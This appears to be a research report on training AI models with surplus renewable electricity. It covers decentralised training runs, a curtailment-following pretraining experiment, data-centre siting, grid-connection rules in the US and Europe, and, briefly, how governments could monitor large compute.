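Outside the big companies, several groups have trained models over the ordinary internet, with volunteers or paid contributors supplying the computers. The FLOP figures below assume six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text, which is a common rule of thumb.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Hardware | Approximate compute | Time lost to communication |
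|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 18% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 17 groups of 8 B200s | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 computers, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | – |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds combining their results. To keep the exchange short, they sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the remainder for later rounds. This cut traffic more than 146-fold.

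The model's scores were close to those of Llama 2 70B, better on some tests and worse on others. Meta trained Llama 2 in a data centre on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models differ in both their data and their training methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much training across several sites lowers a model's scores.

Participants could come and go, and at least 70 took part over the run. This made it hard to plan the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Training programs normally lower the rate on a schedule based on the planned length of the run. When fewer participants turned up than expected, Lidin and colleagues had to hold the rate steady for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. A developer who can't predict next month's surplus power would have the same problem.

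Avraham and colleagues' Pluralis run went further and split the model itself between participants, so that no participant held all of it. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Per unit of computing capacity, the run processed 63% as much text as an H100 data centre would have. In smaller tests, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in the averaging, and recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

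Runs of this kind would suit the small, scattered surpluses on real grids. If each B200 uses 1.7 kW, including cooling and networking, the hardware in an average Covenant-72B round drew about 0.23 MW. Maji and colleagues found that 25.5 MWh was curtailed on a typical day of curtailment at the most affected Texan nodes. That could power the same hardware for more than four days.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known frontier run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. That limit is about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

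In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that the growth will last that long, mainly because small groups will struggle to gather enough chips.

Large companies have the chips, and some already train across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centres are not public. These companies can also afford dedicated fibre, so their multi-site runs are not evidence that low-communication training works at the frontier.

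### A run that followed the surplus

The idea of computing wherever renewable power is plentiful predates today's language models. Zero-carbon Cloud, a project at the University of Chicago, proposed data centres whose demand follows the supply of renewable power. FedZero, from 2024, trained shared models using only surplus renewable energy and idle computers. Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*, point out that FedZero assumed sites could start quickly and exchange results with little overhead, assumptions that don't hold for large language models. They set out to test whether pre-training could cope with the delays.

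They trained a model with 561 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens, using three sites with four A100s each. A coordinating program replayed grid data from 11 January 2026 and decided which sites could run:

- With no site in a surplus window, training stopped.
- With one, that site trained alone and exchanged nothing.
- With two or more, the sites trained in parallel in ten-minute rounds, and the coordinator averaged their models after each round.

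The average gave more weight to sites that had done more work. If b is the number of batches of data that a site processed in the round, then

new model = (b₁ × model₁ + b₂ × model₂ + …) ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + …)

A site that processed 220 batches would therefore count twice as much as one that joined late and processed 110. Unlike DiLoCo, this method has no momentum between rounds.

Each round lost about 115 seconds, 60 to packing and sending the model and 55 to stopping and restarting the training program on the chips. That left roughly 80% of a ten-minute round for training. To avoid constant switching, the coordinator kept a site running until its signal had been off for ten minutes.

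The run began in northern California at about 9 am local time. South Australia joined as the sun rose higher there, and continued alone after California's window closed in mid-afternoon. North Texas joined at about 9 pm local time, when its power can only have been wind, and trained alongside South Australia until the end. The run therefore used two daytime windows in opposite hemispheres and one at night, the kind of combination that avoids simultaneous surpluses.

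| | One site, always on | Two sites, always on | Three sites, following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 17.8 hours | 11.1 hours | 14.6 hours |
| Final perplexity | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Best perplexity during the run | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
| Energy | 36.0 kWh | 36.1 kWh | 37.7 kWh |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model whose training followed the signal ended with a slightly worse score than the single-site model, though its best score was slightly better. With only one run of each kind, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Stopping and starting did no serious damage, and energy use rose by less than 5%.

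Wiesner and colleagues estimate that the run caused 1.38 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, 88% to 95% less than the 11.4 to 27.1 kg it would have caused by running constantly in a single region. They count 97% of the energy as coming from surplus windows. The other 3% went to sites that kept running for a few minutes after their windows closed.

### Testing the result

Wiesner and colleagues identified surplus power using data from WattTime, an organisation that estimates the emissions of whichever power plant would respond to a little extra demand. They counted a region as having a surplus when that estimate fell below 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. They calculated the run's emissions from the same data, so a low total was almost guaranteed if the rule worked as intended. The experiment did not measure curtailment or track electricity prices.

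The signal also did not show how much surplus power there was. Twelve A100s use so little power that any surplus would be enough. Northern California's window covered most of the day, but curtailment across the whole state averaged 39 MW that winter. A 300 MW cluster would have needed far more than the state's surplus on most days, even if all of it had been in one place.

The choice of regions also helped, because Wiesner and colleagues picked four places where such windows are comparatively frequent. They call the selection optimistic, but the fourth region, Germany, still had no window during the test. The computers were not necessarily in the regions whose data the test used, which is fine for testing the software but does not test the local network or power supply.

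Scale is another limit, because the run used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, around two million times less than a run of 10^26. If the 60 seconds for packing and sending the model grew in proportion to its size, a trillion-parameter model would take 30 hours per round. A developer would need much faster connections, compression, or a method like Decoupled DiLoCo that sends pieces while training continues. Starting up a site that has no current copy of the model is harder still. The 14 terabytes in the earlier checkpoint example would take 19 minutes to arrive at 100 Gbps, but over six hours at 5 Gbps, which is longer than many surplus windows.

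The most important number is one that the study does not highlight. The whole job was worth 17.8 hours of work at a single site, and the three sites together were available for 3 × 14.6, or 43.8, hours. The share of chip time that produced useful work was therefore

17.8 ÷ 43.8 ≈ 41%

By the study's timeline, the sites were on for about half of the total time, and startup and averaging delays account for the rest of the loss. The share would have been 30% if Germany had had its own four chips waiting. The two sites that ran constantly reached 80%.

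Following the signal tied up about 104 more GPU-hours than running one site all the time. Those hours were worth about $140 at the October 2026 A100 rental price of $1.35 an hour, while all the electricity for the single-site run would have cost $1.80 at $50/MWh.

A developer can avoid this loss by renting chips only during surplus windows, as the prototype's software could do. But then the cloud company has to find other customers for the remaining hours or charge enough to cover them. If it finds them other users, the site uses power around the clock, like any other data centre. The developer can still claim the cleanest hours for its training run, but other customers' work uses ordinary power.

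### Every site needs its own chips

Spreading a run over several sites makes its progress steadier. If surplus power is available at each of N sites for a share u of the time, and the windows are unrelated, the share of time when at least one site can run is

1 − (1 − u)^N

Using the figure from Yu and colleagues, if three sites each have surplus power 54% of the time, independently of one another, at least one has it 90% of the time. But the chips at each site still run only 54% of the time. The single-site break-even calculation therefore applies to each site, and new accelerators fall far short of breaking even.

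Moving the work also does not reduce the number of chips needed to meet a deadline. At 54% availability, matching one constantly running cluster takes nearly two clusters' worth of chips, whether they are at one site or several.

For the illustrative 300 MW cluster, each additional copy costs about $8.6 billion. The original would use about $530 million of electricity if it ran constantly for four years at $50/MWh. Buying even one extra cluster to use free power therefore costs about 16 times the most it could save.

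Using several sites helps when local surpluses are small. Few places could spare 300 MW behind a congested line, but a developer could place 50 MW in each of six such places. This makes more surplus power usable, but the surpluses don't last any longer.

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

A developer may also want to spread out a run because no single place can supply enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 10 GW of data centres at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of seldom-used capacity. One of these plants, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year.

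That spare capacity is different from surplus power. The gas plants are idle because demand is usually too low to require them, and they would have to burn more gas to supply a data centre. But they can run at any hour, so the chips in Epoch AI's design work constantly.

Epoch AI imagines training a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. At 1.1 billion tokens per step, this takes about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. The design uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites exchange gradients after every step. A 4,800 km ring of fibre cables links the sites, and each connection carries 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

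The time for each exchange has two parts. Sending 72 trillion changes of 16 bits each over a link of 6 petabits per second takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel along the fibre:

0.19 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

This adds less than 5% to the time each step takes, even if training pauses during the exchange, so it would delay the whole run by at most five days.

The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost $90 billion and their server racks another $150 billion. If the racks last four years, five days of rack time costs about $510 million, more than the entire network.

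Given these figures, a large company might prefer buying fibre to using low-communication training, because wasting 1% of the racks' work over four years would cost $1.5 billion, over three times the price of the network. For such a company, the main attraction of methods like Decoupled DiLoCo is that a training run can continue when part of it fails. Groups that have to rely on the public internet don't have the option of buying fibre, so they need low-communication training.

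Epoch AI considers letting sites reduce their power when the grid is under strain. It notes that idle chips are too expensive for sites to do this extensively, but a run across many sites could give a strained site a smaller share of each batch and the others more. With 23 sites, one that halved its power for a few hours would reduce the run's total power by about 2%. This is useful for the occasional cuts that grid operators request.

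Epoch AI also expects companies to build single large campuses as long as they can get the power. More sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated software. A future training method might also need faster communication than long-distance links can provide.

### Sending out the attempts

Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because chips can produce attempts at tasks independently. A remote site needs a recent copy of the model and a list of tasks. It sends back text and scores, which are far smaller than the model's parameters. If the site loses power, the run loses only the attempts in progress.

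The training cluster still has to send the updated model to the other sites repeatedly. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites don't wait for the new version to arrive. They keep producing attempts with one that is a few updates old, often two to five, so the slow connection no longer holds up the work.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training over the internet, used this method for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 computers produced attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much computing as the machines that trained it. At that ratio, 80% of the computing could happen at sites that stop and start, while the other 20% stays in one tightly connected cluster. That cluster would need a stable power supply, and it would run out of attempts to train on if too many sites shut down at once.

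It is uncertain how well training across several sites works for frontier models. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 appears to score below the model it started from, although this may be unrelated to training on scattered computers. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

Because the work comes in small parts, a company can also run it on chips it bought to serve users. When user demand drops at a site with cheap power, that site can produce attempts for a few hours, so the company doesn't have to buy accelerators that would sit idle between surpluses.

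## Where training is built and why

Remote sites can contribute to a training run, but the tightly connected part of the work needs one site with steady power. Since 2025, developers choosing that site have cared most about how soon it can get power, then how much it can get, then tax, then the price of power, and lastly fibre and land. Export rules or local politics can rule a site out. Surplus power mainly affects the price, although it can sometimes help a site connect sooner.

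### What developers weigh

*Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* (Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield) collects estimates of how long data centres wait for a grid connection. The wait averages four years in Europe but is seven to ten years in older hubs such as Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands. In Virginia it is four to seven years. An accelerator ordered when a site applies for its connection could be out of date before the site has power.

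If a developer has already bought the chips and has nowhere else to put them, a month of waiting wastes about $660,000 per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's cost figures. A year of free power would save less than that.

xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in about four months. The site had only an 8 MW grid connection, so xAI brought in 15 gas turbines to supply another 150 MW. A Bloom Energy survey, reported by Inside Climate News, found that developers expect grid power one to two years before utilities can deliver it. According to Bloom, access to power has become the most important factor in choosing a location. Bloom benefits from that conclusion because it sells fuel cells for on-site power, but the waiting times support it.

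The amount of power matters because developers want room to grow. Morstyn and colleagues describe plans for single campuses of up to 5 GW, more than seven times the output of the largest wind node in the Texas data.

Export rules can outweigh any advantage in a site's power supply. In November 2025 the US government authorised state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. At about 1.7 kW per chip, that limits each company to roughly 60 MW of these chips, however much sun or gas its country has. Local politics can be just as decisive. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

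Tax can matter more than the power price because the hardware is so expensive. Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25% state sales tax. If servers and networking make up $6 billion of the illustrative 300 MW cluster's $8.6 billion cost, the exemption is worth $375 million, enough to pay for nearly three years of the cluster's electricity at $50/MWh.

Fibre and land are cheap by comparison. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, laying fibre costs about $60,000 per kilometre, so connecting a site 100 km from the nearest cable would cost around $6 million. Remote land, however, can lack water or face local opposition.

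A data centre can also get connected sooner in an area with surplus power, because a line that is full in one direction may have room in the other. Suppose a windy district has a 500 MW line to the rest of the grid and local customers who use 100 MW. On windy days the line is full of power flowing out, and a 300 MW data centre in the district relieves it. On a still night the line has to bring in 400 MW for the data centre and local customers, which it can do without an upgrade. With a 1 GW campus instead, the district would need 1,100 MW on that still night, so the campus would have to wait for a bigger line or build its own power plant.

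### Three sites in West Texas

Soluna's Dorothy site stands beside a 150 MW wind farm and takes power directly from it. With its second phase, Dorothy has nearly 100 MW of computers, which mainly mine Bitcoin. S&P Global's *Renewable energy curtailment offers a surplus opportunity for Texas data centers* (2026) describes the arrangement as designed to capture energy that the wind farm would otherwise lose to curtailment.

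That energy can't run the whole site. A 150 MW wind farm in a good location might average 60 MW over the year. Soluna estimates that 30% to 40% of renewable energy goes unused at the hundreds of projects it has analysed. Even at that rate, the wind farm next to Dorothy would have an average surplus of only 18 to 24 MW, less than a quarter of what the computers can draw. Across Texas, operators curtailed only 4% to 5% of potential wind output in each year from 2020 to 2025, according to S&P Global. Soluna therefore also buys power that the wind farm could have sold, and uses the grid as a backup. The company gets more than 75% of its energy from green sources, but that includes wind power that other customers would have used.

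IREN's site at Childress began as a large Bitcoin mine. The company's filings list the site's capacity as 750 MW, so the 7.5 GW figure in Inside Climate News is probably an error. IREN buys power from the Texas wholesale market. When the wind drops, it either uses whatever the grid supplies or switches off its mining machines.

Childress is now changing from mining to AI. In November 2025 IREN signed a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft with Nvidia GB300 systems, housed in new buildings with 200 MW of computing load. If the equipment runs constantly, the contract revenue per unit of energy is

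$9.7 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours × 200 MW) ≈ $1,100 per MWh

This is close to the price at which, by Epoch AI's figures, pausing a new accelerator starts to save money. The illustrative Bitcoin machine reaches that point at $29. IREN can keep switching off its miners on afternoons when power is expensive, but it would have little reason to do the same with Microsoft's chips. Childress's grid connection and windy surroundings haven't changed, but the new hardware has turned part of the site into a firm load.

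The Abilene campus, which the developer Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI, is the clearest case of frontier computing in a region with surplus power. Its planned capacity is about 1.2 GW. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it had begun early training and inference there. The site has a grid connection, and Morstyn and colleagues report plans for a 360 MW gas plant on the campus. West Texas wind lowers regional power prices on many days, but OpenAI's work continues when the wind drops.

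### Western China, Norway and Brazil

The Chinese government has tried to move computing towards the country's renewable power. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, begun in 2022, named eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou in the north and west. The government set a target for new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. Planners first intended the western hubs for work that tolerates delay, such as storage and backups, and companies have since added AI training and inference. Chinese developers rarely disclose where they train their models, so it is hard to say how much frontier training takes place in the western hubs.

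When wind and sun fall short, the hubs rely on grids that still run mostly on coal in much of the north. Cheap power has not guaranteed customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the new data centres, including those in the west, were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. US export controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, and spare wind power can't make up for that shortage.

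In northern Norway, the cloud company Nscale and the industrial group Aker are developing an AI data centre near Narvik. They announced a first phase of 230 MW in 2025, and both OpenAI and Microsoft planned that year to use computing there. The site rents out AI computing, which customers can use for training or inference. Power in the region is among the cheapest in Europe because transmission lines can't carry all the surplus to southern Norway.

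Narvik, like Fresno County, has surplus power that it can't export because the transmission line is full. Unlike Fresno County, it gets its power mainly from hydroelectric reservoirs, which can store water through a windless week and release it at night. The main risk is a dry year. Norway's government has also shown that it will restrict cheap power according to how it is used. In 2025 it announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centres for the most power-intensive kinds of cryptocurrency mining.

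Brazil's north-east has strong, steady wind and often generates more wind power than the transmission lines to the south can carry. TikTok, the wind developer Casa dos Ventos and the data-centre company Omnia plan to open a site of about 300 MW at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará, in 2027. The site is intended for TikTok's own services, which need storage and inference rather than frontier training. New wind farms are to supply its electricity under contract, and the national grid is to cover hours with too little wind.

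Pecém also has a tax-favoured export zone and landing points for undersea cables nearby, but Brazil's grid operator at first refused the connection because it feared it would destabilize the local network. A region can have surplus energy over the year and still lack the equipment to keep voltage steady for one very large customer.

### Near it, buying it or running only on it

Announcements about these sites tend to blur three arrangements. A data centre may be near surplus power but use it only by chance. It may buy surplus power when it is available and other power the rest of the time. Or it may run only on surplus power and stop when that runs out. A site that runs only on surplus power will usually be near it, but a nearby site may also use other power.

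| Site | Main work | Supply when wind or sun falls | Near surplus power | Buys it when available | Runs only on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothy, Texas | Bitcoin mining | Texas grid, or switches off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Childress, Texas | Bitcoin mining, AI for Microsoft | Texas grid; miners can switch off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abilene, Texas | Frontier training and inference | Texas grid and on-site gas | Yes | Not disclosed | No |
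| Western hubs, China | Storage, cloud services, AI | Grid, with much coal power | Yes | Partly, through green power contracts | No |
| Narvik, Norway | Rented AI computing (planned) | Hydropower from reservoirs | Yes | Yes, through low regional prices | No |
| Pecém, Brazil | TikTok services (planned) | National grid | Yes | Through contracts with new wind farms | No |

None of the six sites runs only on surplus power, even though surplus power suits mining far better than training. Seasonal variation alone makes it hard to rely on surplus power in Texas, where S&P Global counts 1.9 TWh of curtailed wind and solar power in March 2025 and 0.145 TWh in August. S&P Global expects AI companies to want the grid as a backup because they have invested too much in training hardware to accept the downtime.

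The middle claim means little without a figure for how much surplus electricity a site buys. A data centre can contract for as much wind power as it uses in a year and still draw on gas plants every windless night. To check the claim, an outsider would need hourly records of the site's consumption, the wind farm's output and its curtailment orders, which companies rarely publish.

### Accepting cuts for an earlier connection

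A site can help the grid more by cutting its demand on the few days when power is scarce than by adding demand at midday in April. Utilities plan lines and power plants for the highest demand of the year. If a new customer agrees to use less power at those times, the utility may be able to connect it before finishing the upgrades that full service would require. Muthiah and Parmar, of the consultancy ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom* (2026) that developers in markets short of supply increasingly have to bring either their own power or flexibility.

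Accepting power cuts in exchange for an earlier grid connection is worthwhile even when chip time is expensive. Cutting the illustrative 300 MW cluster's power by 25% for 200 hours a year costs about $5 million with power caps, or $17 million if the operator pauses servers instead. Owning the accelerators costs $5.9 million a day, so connecting one day earlier would pay for a year of cuts made with caps, and connecting three days earlier would pay for a year of pauses. The gain is smaller if the developer could have used the chips elsewhere while waiting, but few developers have hundreds of spare megawatts.

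The best-known estimate of how much room these cuts could free comes from Duke University. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues examined nine years of hourly demand in 22 balancing areas, the parts of the grid within which an operator matches supply and demand. Together they serve about 95% of peak demand in the United States. The researchers assumed that each area could always serve as much as its highest past summer or winter peak. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep the total below that ceiling:

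curtailment rate = energy the new load gives up ÷ energy it would use at full power all year

Suppose a hypothetical grid has a past peak of 100 GW, and its existing demand exceeds 90 GW for 200 hours a year, averaging 92 GW in those hours. A new 10 GW load would raise that average to 102 GW. To stay within the past peak, the new load would have to cut its use by an average of 2 GW over the 200 hours, or 400 GWh in total. It would use 87,600 GWh a year at full power, so its curtailment rate would be about 0.46%.

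The study raised the new load until the rate reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment rate | Room for new load, United States | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

At 0.5%, the PJM grid, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Virginia, had the most room for new load, about 18 GW. Texas had room for about 10 GW. At that rate, the average cut is only about a quarter of the new load, so a battery or power caps could often provide it.

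These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The study did not model the transmission lines inside each area, so a region may have room for new demand while the substation next to a proposed campus has none. It also assumed that enough power plants would be available whenever demand approached the old peak, although plants close and break down. Every new factory or data centre that takes firm service also uses up some of the room.

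PJM's position in 2026 shows how quickly the margin can disappear. Gayed's investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026) reports that PJM's auction for power plant capacity in 2028/29 fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement. That requirement includes a reserve that the Duke calculation leaves out, so the shortfall doesn't disprove the 18 GW estimate, but it does mean PJM would probably call for cuts more often than the historical demand data suggest.

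### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has made some flexibility compulsory. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, signed in June 2025, sets connection rules for new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 MW, a threshold the state's utility regulator may lower. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for a first study and show that they control the land. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop this one, a rule aimed at developers who apply in several places and build in one.

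The law provides for cuts in three main ways:

- Large customers connected after 2025 need equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to shed firm load. Some critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt.
- ERCOT can direct a site whose backup generators cover at least half its demand to run them or reduce its draw, once it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market.
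- ERCOT must create a paid service in which sites of at least 75 MW compete to offer reductions before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The paid service excludes any large customer that already cuts its demand in response to the wholesale price. A Bitcoin mine that switches off on afternoons when power is expensive can't join, and neither could a training cluster that followed surplus power. The exclusion makes sense for ERCOT, because paying for a reduction that would have happened anyway adds nothing to the reserves. A developer therefore has to choose between following prices and selling emergency cuts.

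Sites like Dorothy face a separate review. If a new large load would share a connection with an existing power plant, ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects, and the regulator then has 60 days to decide. The regulator may require the data centre to reduce its load during certain events. If the regulator misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The rule does not apply to plants that registered with a large load on site from the start, which favours building the data centre and the wind farm together. The adopted rule is in the Texas Register.

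Senate Bill 6 may also change how Texas divides transmission costs among customers. The state bases a large part of each customer's charge on its demand during the system peaks of June, July, August and September. A customer that predicts those four peaks and switches off can avoid most of the charge, and miners have saved money this way. The law ordered the regulator to consider other methods, such as counting more peaks, and to amend its rules by the end of 2026. Spreading the charge over more hours would reduce the savings from a few well-timed shutdowns.

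Under the Texas law, agreeing to power cuts does not in itself move a project up the queue, so the state offers less in return for flexibility than the term "flexible load" implies. Better sorting of applications is meant to speed up connections instead. In June 2026 the regulator approved a process in which ERCOT studies requests in batches and separates out speculative projects, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026). The detailed connection standards were still in draft in March 2026, when the regulator voted to publish them for comment, as Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports.

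### Federal rules and PJM

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission in most of the United States, but not in most of Texas. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or reform them. One of the order's five topics was new transmission services for flexible loads. According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC acts on large load integration key issues addressed*, FERC reasoned that existing services may not fit customers willing and able to limit their use of the grid.

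The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers a windy strip of the country from North Dakota to the Texas Panhandle, has gone furthest towards explicitly trading earlier grid access for curtailment. Under a service that FERC approved in June 2026, a large load can use spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while it waits for firm service. In return, the load agrees to cuts during grid emergencies, Utility Dive reports. A separate route offers a 90-day study to loads that connect together with new or planned generation, according to SPP. Modo Energy's *HILLGA* lists another option, still under development, for loads that reduce their demand in response to price, which would come closest to a connection designed for surplus power.

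PJM offers new choices to data centres that share a site with a power plant. FERC ordered them in December 2025 and settled many of the terms in June 2026. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* sets out the three new services:

- Interim non-firm service lets a data centre take interruptible power until the network upgrades for full service are ready.
- Firm contract demand reserves a fixed amount from the grid. A 500 MW campus with 400 MW of its own reliable generation could reserve 100 MW, and would pay a penalty for taking more.
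- Non-firm contract demand provides power when the system has room, with cuts before firm customers lose anything.

According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, customers on the interim service do not pay for power plant capacity but must accept cuts ahead of emergencies. At the $325 per MW-day that Gayed reports for the 2028/29 auction, a 300 MW site would save about $36 million a year. Owning the illustrative cluster's accelerators costs that much every six days, so the earlier start would still be worth far more than the saving.

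PJM tried to extend compulsory flexibility to other data centres. Its August 2026 plan would have cut power first to new loads of 50 MW or more during shortages, unless they brought their own new capacity. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the commission found it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Most data centres are retail customers, and states regulate retail service. The decision left the matter largely with the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

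The grid operators filed further reforms in November. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible loads and rules for bringing new capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year review would be much shorter than the waits in Virginia, but construction would add to it. At the end of 2026, approved rules in SPP let a developer start earlier by accepting occasional cuts in power, while in PJM the easiest way to make that trade is to build beside a power plant.

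### Flexible connections in Europe

Flexible connection agreements have appeared in at least fifteen EU member states, according to Agora Energiewende's *Value and enablers of data centre flexibility in Europe* (2026). The agreements differ between countries, and many do not suit the way data centres operate. Agora Energiewende wants regulators, grid operators and data-centre companies to agree on common templates, so that a developer would know before building the most it could lose.

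The amount of interruption a grid contract allows matters a great deal for training. The Dutch grid operator TenneT offers a contract that guarantees transmission for at least 85% of the hours in a year, and it estimated that such off-peak contracts could free about 9 GW of grid capacity. The other 15% comes to 1,314 hours, more than seven times the 177 hours in the Duke study's middle case. If a 300 MW cluster had to stop completely for all of those hours, the idle accelerators would cost about $320 million a year. A developer might still sign if the alternative were a seven-year wait, but it would then buy batteries or generators to cover many of the hours without guaranteed power.

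Ireland's energy regulator adopted a policy in December 2025 that requires new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to their demand, either on site or nearby. This lets them connect to a crowded grid without having to stop computing.

Morstyn and colleagues report that Britain spends close to £1 billion a year paying wind farms to switch off. Because Britain has a single national electricity price, a data centre in Scotland gets no discount for using that wind. To steer demand towards the surplus, the government announced in November 2025 a discount of up to £24 per MWh for data centres in designated Scottish zones. In Epoch AI's cost model, that discount is worth roughly 3% of the total cost of running frontier hardware. The faster grid connections promised in the same zones are probably a stronger attraction.

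### Which regions gain

Rewarding flexibility would mainly help crowded grids with short peaks, many of which already host data-centre hubs. A site in Virginia or the Netherlands that agreed to cut its power use on request could stay close to fibre, customers and skilled workers and use ordinary power for most of the year. The reward would help California's Central Valley less, because surplus power there comes around midday in spring, while requests for cuts would mostly come on hot summer evenings. A new cluster there would still need firm supply at night.

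If constant power matters most, places with hydropower, nuclear plants or plentiful gas, such as northern Norway and Pennsylvania, have the advantage. The Gulf states could join them as far as export licences allow. Large buyers already pay for constant power. Gayed reports that Google agreed in October 2026 to buy 20 years of output from 890 MW of new nuclear capacity, created by upgrading existing reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

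Texas does well either way, since it has wind and sun for the cheap hours, gas for the rest, and enough open land for gigawatt campuses. SPP's territory has a similar mix and clearer terms for connecting sooner in exchange for accepting power cuts. South Australia and north-eastern Brazil have plenty of surplus power but need more storage, firm generation or stronger lines before they can supply a frontier training run around the clock. Until then, they are better suited to cryptocurrency miners, short jobs and computing that a company can easily move.

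## Monitoring compute that stops, starts and moves

Some AI computing may move to sites where cheap power is intermittent, even if the core of a frontier run stays where power is steady. Governments that want to track large training runs would then have to follow work that pauses, resumes and spreads over several sites. Compute monitoring refers to the methods an outside party can use to learn where large AI computing takes place and what it is used for. Some of these methods work best on a large, steady run at one site, while others would work about as well on a run that follows surplus power.

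### Why governments might want to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers may release powerful models widely only after testing whether the models would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that follows such a rule may fall behind a rival that ignores it, so rivals may agree to it only if they can check each other's compliance. Checks could also matter within a country, because existing rules based on training compute rely on figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out.

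Some researchers want governments to prepare to restrict AI training, even if they never do. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a government that loses track of AI chips today could not restrain training later, even if it came to see the risks as unacceptable. Barnett's plan would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Barnett accepts that monitoring matters less to governments that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could leak trade secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power.

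Computing is easier to monitor than data or ideas because it needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

### What an outsider can observe

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds waste heat and transmission lines as clues. It also recommends using electricity data, which states may share more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

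Once a site is known, monitors still need to learn what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe security features that could log a chip's work, devices that could record data passing between chips, and sensors that could measure power use. Many of these still have to be built or tested. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but it is hard to predict how well they would work.

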